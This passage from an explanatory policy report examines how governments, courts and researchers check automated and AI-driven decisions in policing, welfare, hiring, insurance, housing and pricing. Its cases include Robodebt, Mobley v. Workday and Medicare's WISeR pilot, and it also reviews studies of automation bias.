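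William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of biometrics, welcomed the plan. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards will be in the statute itself, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. The answers depend on the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet presented to Parliament when he wrote.

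Use of the cameras may spread before the law is in place. The day after the announcement, *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that the Home Office was considering live facial recognition for immigration enforcement at transport hubs and public events.

### American immigration enforcement and memo M-25-21

Agents from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection already identify people this way on the street. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes Mobile Fortify, a phone app that scans a person's face and searches for it in several government databases. Agents from both agencies used it in a campaign in Minnesota in early 2026. The city of Minneapolis estimates that the campaign included 4,000 arrests.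 ICE also plans to give a face-scanning app to local police, potentially in more than a thousand agencies, according to *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026).

The main federal rules for such tools are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memo M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. The memo sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as rights or safety. A system can still be high-impact if an employee approves its output. The memo presumes that facial recognition by police, risk assessments of immigrants and the detection of benefit fraud are high-impact.

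An agency that uses high-impact AI must:

- test the system before use;
- write an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system;
- monitor the system's performance and any harm it does;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
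- let users and the public give feedback, again where appropriate.

If a system does not meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it. But the agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Small, short pilots are exempt. The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices even for their other systems.

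M-25-21 gives the public no rights, so someone ICE detained after a false match could not sue the agency for skipping the test. That person might not even know about the match. According to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025), the Biden administration's memo required agencies to notify people negatively affected by AI and to let people opt out of AI-enabled decisions. M-25-21 dropped both requirements.

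### How agencies met the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, and the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, had not published updates.

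DHS updated its AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had more than 50 high-impact uses and had generally filled in the fields on risk. But some entries had become less informative. The border agency decided, without giving a reason, that its tool for checking travellers' identities by phone was no longer high-impact, and deleted what it had written about the tool's risks. ICE also deleted risk information about its licence-plate tracking tool, which it reclassified as a pilot although the tool had been in operation since September 2025.

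ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to disappear while their cases were pending. The inventory does not show how often the score was wrong.

Agencies have hardly used waivers, perhaps because reclassifying a system is easier. A waiver requires a written risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and yearly recertification. To decide that a system is not high-impact, an official must send the agency's chief AI officer a written explanation, which OMB sees only if it asks. The agency is supposed to publish a summary in both cases. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a third-party compilation of the agencies' 2025 lists, counts 445 high-impact systems and another 110 that agencies had presumed to be high-impact but decided were not. Some of those reclassifications may well be correct. A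 search function for visa records, for example, may not be the main basis for any decision.

The published lists are also incomplete. The FBI listed 50 uses of AI for 2025, but its top AI official later said it had 139 approved uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). Some of the additional uses may be new. The Justice Department also acknowledges that it withholds some information because of legal restrictions, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

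Even a complete entry may reveal little. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the DHS inventory of January 2026 contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But the entries for immigration enforcement tools contained little about how well the tools performed. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford conclude in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

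### Who can inspect intelligence agencies?

Intelligence agencies don't have to publish a list of their AI uses, so outsiders depend on the few bodies that can read secret files. The Biden-era memo also left out national security systems because, according to OMB (2024), the president had assigned them to a separate memorandum. OMB stressed that agencies still had to manage the risks of these systems, but the public cannot easily check whether they do.

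In the United States, each agency's inspector general can examine classified records, and the intelligence committees of Congress can question officials in private. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counter-terrorism programmes, lost its quorum in January 2025 after President Trump removed its Democratic members. In the UK, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, inspects how agencies use surveillance powers. The Dutch oversight committee, the CTIVD, has direct access to the intelligence services' systems. Both publish reports but keep their most sensitive findings secret.

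These oversight bodies have published little about particular AI systems. One exception is a report by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, on the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office. Much of it concerns obstacles to adopting AI, such as tight budgets and old computer systems. But the FBI also told the inspectors that commercial products may contain AI it cannot verify, because suppliers do not usually give it the technical details. Even an inspector with full access to the FBI's files would therefore usually not find those details.

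GAO asked a panel of experts to identify the main privacy challenges in using AI. The panel identified ten, and GAO found that OMB's government-wide guidance did not fully address eight of them.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly review can fail even when nothing is classified. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated process to accuse hundreds of thousands of people of having received too much in benefits. It worked as follows:

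1. The tax office sent the benefits agency each person's income for the year, as employers had reported it.
2. Software compared this with the income the person had reported every two weeks while receiving benefits.
3. If the figures did not match, the agency asked the person to explain, sometimes about work done years earlier.
4. If she did not reply or could not find her payslips, the software spread her annual income evenly over the year and recalculated her benefits.
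5. The agency demanded the difference, sometimes with a 10% penalty, and could pass the debt to private collectors.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and then lost her job. For the remaining 13 fortnights she correctly reported no income and received a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

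Her annual income of A$13,000 averaged A$500 a fortnight. The software would therefore assume that she had earned A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had earned nothing. It would cut her benefit for each of those fortnights by half of A$400, or A$200, and demand 13 × A$200 = A$2,600, although she owed nothing. Averaging gives reliable results only for people with steady incomes, and many people claim benefits because their incomes are not steady.

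In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them and agreed to repay it. It also paid A$112 million in compensation and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. A royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

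Several existing checks might have stopped the scheme. Before it began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging did not fit the law, but the government went ahead. Staff had previously examined about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand. The automated system sent about that many notices a week, and recipients had to prove them wrong.

From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. These rulings cancelled individual debts, but the tribunal did not publish them. The department kept using the method and did not appeal, though an appeal could have produced a public ruling that applied to everyone. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not settle whether the debts were legal, and the royal commission later found that officials had misled him. The scheme continued until November 2019,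 when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

The newer rules on AI would probably not have covered Robodebt. It calculated averages with a fixed formula, which the AI Act does not normally cover. M-25-21 likewise excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". An agency can wrongly take money from hundreds of thousands of people using simple arithmetic, so rules for benefit offices should cover all automated decisions.

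### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam tried much harder to avoid harm. It wanted a model called Smart Check to help decide which benefit applications to investigate for errors or fraud. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the real problems and treat groups more equally than its caseworkers did. It let MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examine the project, and they published the results in 2025.

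The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They used 15 characteristics of each applicant, leaving out nationality and gender, and chose a type of model whose scores they could explain. They also consulted outside experts and a council representing benefit recipients, which opposed the project.

Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. Leaving out nationality had not prevented this, because other characteristics can substitute for it. The developers then gave some past cases more weight and others less, which greatly reduced the difference in the test data.

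In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. It flagged more applicants for investigation than intended and was no better than caseworkers at identifying the cases that needed it. The correction had worked on past cases, but with new applicants the model was biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The city dropped the model in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000.

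Amsterdam tested one model on one group of applicants, and the caseworkers are biased too, so the pilot doesn't prove that a fair fraud model is impossible. Tests on past data alone would have made the model look ready. The city found the problem only because it had planned a live trial, measured errors by group and was willing to stop.

### A legal basis before use

Liberty, a British civil liberties group, wants Parliament to list the purposes for which police may use facial recognition and similar technology. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) also calls for independent authorisation and an independent oversight body. The Metropolitan Police now writes the policy that limits its own cameras, and could change it without a vote in Parliament.

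Agencies worry that a detailed statute would soon be out of date. The Home Office's *Options assessment* calls for rules that adapt as technology develops and support "fast, wide and safe" adoption of AI. *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) proposes a reasonable compromise in which a statute sets the general rules and main safeguards while secondary legislation covers specific technologies. Urgent cases are also a weak reason to reject independent authorisation, since the EU's 24-hour rule already allows for them.

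The British plan covers the police and other public bodies, but only their use of biometrics and similar technologies. JUSTICE (2026), a legal reform group, wants the law to cover any tool used in law enforcement to profile people or draw conclusions about them, including those used by the benefits department, the tax authority and local councils. The law would then cover fraud models like Amsterdam's.

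### Inspectors with security clearance

An inspector with security clearance could test a secret system without revealing it to suspects or foreign governments. The inspector would need to work outside the agency, unlike the reviewer M-25-21 requires, and to see error rates as well as paperwork. To deal with the FBI's problem, agencies' contracts with suppliers would also have to guarantee access to technical details.

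Agencies fear that more checks would slow them down. The FBI told the inspector general that changing policies could create a backlog of AI uses waiting for approval by its ethics council. FBI director Kash Patel says people alone could never get through the thousands of tips the bureau receives every week, and credits AI triage with helping to prevent a school shooting, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*. That is a good reason to let software sort urgent tips, but inspectors could still check a sample afterwards, including tips the software ranked low. This would show whether the software misses real threats, without delaying anyone.

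### Notice to the person affected

The Biden-era requirement to notify people would be the simplest of these safeguards to restore. Police and intelligence agencies object that notice could warn a suspect or reveal their methods. In many cases they could delay notice until the investigation ended. A person stopped in the street already knows that officers are interested in him, so telling him that a facial recognition match led to the stop would reveal little, and he could then ask for the match to be checked.

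Benefit offices have less reason for secrecy once they demand money. Robodebt's victims received letters, but many did not understand that the agency had averaged their income. A useful notice would have shown the calculation. The student in the earlier example would have seen that the software assumed an income of A$500 for each fortnight after she lost her job, and she could have told the agency at once that the figure was wrong.

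## Who checks AI decisions on jobs, medical cover, housing and prices?

Private companies have more freedom than police forces and benefit offices. An employer can reject an applicant for any reason the law does not forbid, and a shop can usually charge what it likes. People who want to challenge a company's software therefore depend largely on older laws about discrimination, insurance, credit reports and competition, and in the United States they often have to sue.

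### Applicant screening and *Mobley v. Workday*

A popular job advertisement can attract thousands of applications. Screening software scores each one against the job description, and a recruiter may read from the highest score down until she has enough people to interview. If she stops at the 60th application, everyone ranked lower is rejected without a person having read their application.

American federal law bars employers from discriminating by race, sex, disability, age (against people of 40 or over) and some other characteristics. It also covers disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice excludes one group much more often than others without a good enough business reason. Software that favours recent graduates could have a disparate impact on older applicants even if it doesn't use dates of birth. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces these laws, and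 applicants can also sue.

The laws were written for employers and employment agencies, and Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against Workday tests whether they also bind a company that only supplies the software. Mobley is Black and over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with employers that use Workday's software, and has got none of them. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

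In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Workday's argument that a software vendor is not an employer. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have given it one of their traditional tasks, such as rejecting applicants. At the hearing, she had asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination because they would not know about the design, so nobody would be liable unless the vendor was.

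That ruling took Mobley's allegations as true, as courts do at this stage. In May 2025 Lin let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In March 2026 she held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims over age. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held the opposite, so a higher court could still overturn her decision. In June she also allowed claims under California law, although Workday objected that many of the applicants and jobs were outside the state (People of Color in Tech, *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed*, 2026). None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates.

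Proving that may be difficult. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports the company's argument that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of them. Each employer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features, and applicants cannot see which employers have done so. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages. Leaving out age may prevent deliberate discrimination, but it makes accidental discrimination harder to detect. An expert could perhaps estimate ages from graduation years. Mobley's CV, for example, shows he finished college in 1995.

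Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe getting the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected wherever they applied. A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at the 112 employers. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

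The federal government is now less likely to bring such a case itself. The EEOC supported Mobley under President Biden, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases as low a priority as possible. That leaves private lawsuits and a few local rules, such as New York City's law on auditing hiring tools. Another private lawsuit accuses Eightfold AI of compiling reports on applicants without their knowledge and ranking them by "likelihood of success". The plaintiffs want the court to treat the reports as consumer reports, which would give applicants the right to see them and dispute mistakes.

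Until the AI Act's high-risk duties start, job applicants in the EU rely mainly on data protection authorities and on discrimination claims in national courts. Under EU law, once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. But in 2012 the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired somebody else. Ius Laboris' *Managing the Machine*, a survey of lawyers at 29 employment law firms around the world, found that the most common gaps included transparency, bias and the difficulty of contesting automated decisions.

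### Software that manages workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign work, track its pace, set pay or discipline workers. A delivery app, for example, may offer a courier a job, time the trip and lower his rating if he turns down too many offers. He may then get fewer jobs, and the app may eventually suspend his account.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers people who work through such apps, including those who are self-employed. The platform must:

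- tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and the main factors these systems use;
- not process data about their emotional state or private conversations, or predict whether they will join a union;
- have a person take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account;
- give written reasons for such a decision and, if the worker asks for a review, reply within two weeks;
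- evaluate the systems' effects at least every two years, together with workers' representatives.

A warehouse employee gets none of these specific rights, even if software sets his pace and flags him for dismissal when he falls behind. He can rely on the GDPR, on national dismissal law and, in some countries, on a works council. Many ordinary employers now use tools similar to those of platforms, so the difference is harder to justify than when few others managed people by software. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules for all workers.

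A Dutch case shows why the requirement for a human decision is useful. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The company said its staff had reviewed the cases, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that their role was more than symbolic. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore applied. The drivers had to go to court to establish this, whereas the directive requires a human decision from the start.

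The United States has no equivalent federal law. California and New York require large warehouses to tell workers their quotas. California's legislature also passed a bill that would have required human review before an employer dismissed or disciplined someone based on software output. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

### Insurers that predict how much care a patient needs

American health insurers require doctors to get approval before giving many treatments, a practice known as prior authorisation. Software can check a request against the insurer's rules. It can also predict how much care a patient will need, and the prediction becomes a limit if the insurer stops paying on the day the care was predicted to end.

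The best-known example is nH Predict, a tool from a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing her with millions of earlier patients. Suppose half of patients like her needed a nursing home for up to 16 days and the other half for longer. Sixteen days may be a good prediction, but an insurer that always stopped paying then would cut off half of these patients too early.

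In November 2023 the families of two men who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that the company used the nH Predict tool to override doctors despite knowing that patients won about 90% of their appeals. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps staff plan care and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims, mainly because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue because UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that clinicians would decide. He made no finding about how often the tool is wrong.

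The 90% figure covers only refusals that patients appealed, so it is not an error rate for all refusals. The families also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, or two in every 1,000 refused. Those two appeals provide little evidence about the other 998 patients, who may have had weaker cases or been too ill to argue.

Figures from outside the lawsuit show a similar pattern for Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that these insurers denied 12% of standard requests. Patients rarely appealed, but 67% of the denials they did appeal were overturned. For care after a hospital stay, 95% of appealed denials were overturned, according to an inspector general's report cited in a letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. DelBene (2026)). A Senate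 committee found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. None of these figures separates the effect of software from that of other changes.

Federal rules limit how insurers can use these predictions. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, and a qualified professional must review any refusal on medical grounds. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, enforces these rules. In *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026) still call for more transparency about how AI tools approve or deny claims.

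Several states also require a clinician to decide. Since January 2025, California has let only a licensed physician or other competent health professional refuse or delay care on medical grounds. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed related laws. But federal law largely keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage or the health plans that large employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work. A law like California's would probably not have helped the families in Minnesota.

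In the EU, public systems and statutory insurers pay for most care, so patients usually challenge a refusal through social security law. The AI Act's high-risk list includes eligibility for public health care and the pricing of health insurance, but does not expressly mention a private insurer's refusal of a claim. Article 22 of the GDPR covers such a refusal only if no person is meaningfully involved in the decision.

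### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Until 2026, traditional Medicare seldom required prior authorisation. On 1 January CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as epidural injections for back pain.

GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains the procedure. A doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient, or treat first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Technology companies use AI to help with both kinds of review. If the company rejects the request, Medicare refuses the claim, and the patient or doctor can appeal. CMS requires a clinician to review every denial.

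CMS pays the companies a share of the average cost of each service they refuse. In simplified terms, if a treatment costs $1,000 and the company's share is 10%, a refusal earns it $100 and an approval earns it nothing. The company loses the payment if the refusal is overturned on appeal, but that is a weak deterrent if few patients appeal. CMS also lowers the pay of companies that work slowly or inaccurately. The digital rights group EFF, which sued to obtain the programme's records, found that a low quality score reduces their pay by only 5% to 10%, so the refusal would still earn at least $90.

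The first results are partial. EFF's records show that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health, denied more requests than it approved. One request waited 83 days for an answer that should have taken three days. According to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. If those figures cover the same requests, more than half of those not approved at first were approved later. By comparison, Medicare Advantage insurers approved over 92% of requests at least in part in 2024.

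Some patients got their treatment, but only after delays. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who has had quarterly spinal injections for several years. In February his clinic told him he now needed approval, and he spent ten hours travelling to get one injection. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to be finished within about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved.

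Many of the documented failures had little to do with AI. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, and in Ohio the online portal missed two deadlines. The Ohio company had told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Hanson notes that the letters are not proof that anyone lost necessary care. They also contain little evidence of how well the software judges medical need, and by June CMS had not published comprehensive data that would show this.

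GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. Government funding expires on 11 December 2026, so Congress could still end the pilot in the next spending bill.

### Tenant screening scores

Many American landlords buy a score that predicts whether an applicant will be a reliable tenant. In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat using a government housing voucher that covered part of the rent. A company called SafeRent gave her a low score, and the landlord's agent refused her. She offered evidence that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years, but the agent replied that it did not accept appeals.

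Louis and others sued, alleging that the score relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent and ignored their vouchers. The plaintiffs said vouchers covered about 73% of the rent on average. At that rate, the tenant of a $1,600-a-month flat would pay $432, so an old credit card debt is less useful for predicting whether the landlord will be paid. They argued that the scoring method had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent replied that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 the court let the housing discrimination claims against it continue.

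SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. For five years, it may not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless an independent body has validated the score. This remedy is unusually practical because it requires an outside test before use, which no American housing law does. But it binds only one company, and the case never went to trial, so no court decided whether the scores were discriminatory.

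Two federal laws apply to tenant screening. The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination, and the housing department or the tenant can enforce it. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord who rejects an applicant because of a screening report must tell her so and name the company that supplied it. She can then get a free copy and dispute false entries. This helps if the report confuses her with somebody else, but it would not have helped Louis, whose complaint was about how SafeRent weighed true information.

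The EU's AI Act does not list tenant screening by private landlords as high-risk, although a score that measures creditworthiness would be. For now, tenants get more protection from the GDPR. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a company that calculates a tenant's score may itself be responsible for an automated decision if landlords rely heavily on the score. EU law also prohibits racial discrimination in housing.

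### Software that recommends rents

Software can also raise rents for tenants whose applications were accepted. RealPage, a Texas company, collected private data on rents and vacancies from competing landlords and used it to recommend a rent for each flat. If ten landlords in a neighbourhood follow recommendations based on one another's data, rents can rise without the landlords speaking to each other. In 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that such software cost tenants in the affected flats an average of $70 a month.

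The Justice Department sued RealPage under competition law in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. Under its terms, RealPage could not use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent, and any private data it trains its models on would have to be at least twelve months old. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance. The company admitted no wrongdoing and would pay no fine. In a separate case brought by tenants, more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay over $141 million.

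A model trained on old data can still estimate how much rent tenants will tolerate, so the settlement weakens coordination between landlords but may not end it. New York state has gone further by banning software that coordinates rents between landlords. In the EU, the Commission and national authorities could treat a similar exchange of data as an illegal agreement between competitors. In both places, competition authorities enforce the rules, and they look at a whole market. A tenant cannot ask anyone to review the rent that software recommended for her, and she is unlikely to know that it made a recommendation.

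### Personalised prices

Personalised pricing means charging people different prices for the same thing based on data about them. Suppose a shop normally sells headphones for $100. Its software offers them for $115 to a customer who has a new phone and rarely compares prices, and for $90 to a customer who hesitates. The second customer gains, which is why some economists defend the practice. But the software may also learn to charge more to people who are in a hurry, ill or bad at comparing offers.

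New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a free-speech challenge from retailers. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. The business does not have to reveal which data it used or whether other customers pay less, so customers who see the notice can't tell how much they might be overpaying.

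In December 2025 Consumer Reports, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union published a test of the grocery delivery service Instacart, in which volunteers looked up the same groceries at the same shops at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said that it varied prices at random and did not use personal data. If so, the New York law, which covers only prices set using personal data, would not have required a notice, even though customers were paying different prices without knowing it. Instacart ended its price tests later that month.

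EU consumer law has required a similar notice since 2022, and national consumer authorities enforce it. Article 13 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would add the first specific ban. Sellers could not use profiling to set personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm when they know "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable.

That threshold narrows the ban considerably. Suppose a games company's software estimates a 60% chance that a player is under 18 and raises the price of an upgrade. That is probably not reasonable certainty, so the ban would not apply. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that sellers would not have to process any extra data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. This protects privacy, but it also rewards companies that avoid finding out. Article 13 would also not help the customer who pays $115 for headphones, because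 she is an adult who is merely careless about prices.

### Credit as the contrast

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they must give specific reasons, such as too much existing debt, and cannot just say that the applicant scored too low. Recent changes leave that duty in place but weaken checks for discrimination. Besides the president's order on disparate impact, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its fair-lending rules. Regulators would then have less cause to check whether a model refuses Black applicants more often than equally reliable white ones, a pattern that the reasons for a single refusal cannot reveal. Public confidence was already low, with only 8% of 4,073 Americans in a 2025 survey saying that current laws adequately protected them from AI in financial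 services, according to Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance*.

### The field with the least protection

People have less protection against AI decisions on prices than on jobs, medical cover or housing. A patient can appeal against a refusal, a rejected tenant can see their screening report, and a job applicant can at least sue for discrimination. A shopper in New York or the EU gets a notice that a price is personalised, but most other Americans do not get even that. No law in New York or the EU requires a seller to test its pricing software, justify a price or have a person review it. Discrimination law is also weaker for prices, because the main US federal act on equal treatment by businesses covers hotels, restaurants and theatres but not ordinary shops.

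The harm from a single price is usually small, so few people would sue over it, and lawmakers have had more urgent reasons to regulate hospitals and landlords. Contract law also treats a price as an offer that the customer is free to refuse. That assumption is reasonable when everyone sees the same price and can compare it with other sellers' prices, but it is harder to defend when the seller knows which customers will not compare.

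## Does a human reviewer catch the machine's errors?

Many rules on AI-driven decisions rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, Colorado will let rejected tenants ask for human review, and Medicare's pilot requires a clinician to review every denial. These rules protect people only if reviewers can tell a wrong result from a right one, and experiments suggest they often can't.

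### Green's objection to human oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. The policies depend on people knowing when to overrule software, but Green found that most of the evidence suggests they don't. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score.

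Part of the difficulty is that an agency usually buys software because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to find the software's mistakes. Green argues that judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one's own.

He also objects that human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, despite knowing of concerns about errors and bias. The court relied on judges' freedom to disagree with the score, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be reliable.

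Oversight rules can also shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The system his department had chosen was, by his own admission, wrong 96% of the time.

Green's case is strong, but he cites at least one exception. Staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors, so people can sometimes catch a machine's mistakes.

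### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's research centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public add up numbers and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models, which used gender and nationality, favoured men and Germans. The "fair" models used neither attribute.

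In Italy and Germany, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Some had no AI, some had a fair model and some had a generic model. They earned more if the applicant they picked performed well. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make the reviewers more cautious. They were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women, but with the generic model they discriminated against women and against Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

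Yet these professionals often rejected the model's advice. Even when it clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Biased advice can evidently shift the overall result even if reviewers reject much of it, so frequent overrides don't show that review is working. The European Commission (2025), which had proposed human oversight as a safeguard in the AI Act, concluded that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

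### Identifying aircraft in seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

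Participants changed their answers in 23% of these rounds. When the advice came from an AI, those with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. A little knowledge may therefore make people too trusting, so a short training course may not be enough. But switching isn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was right.

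In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. On the easier aircraft, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, against 18.2% for the public. Military training might explain the difference, though the study cannot prove it. The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice, which both groups rejected in about 45% of all the trials analysed.

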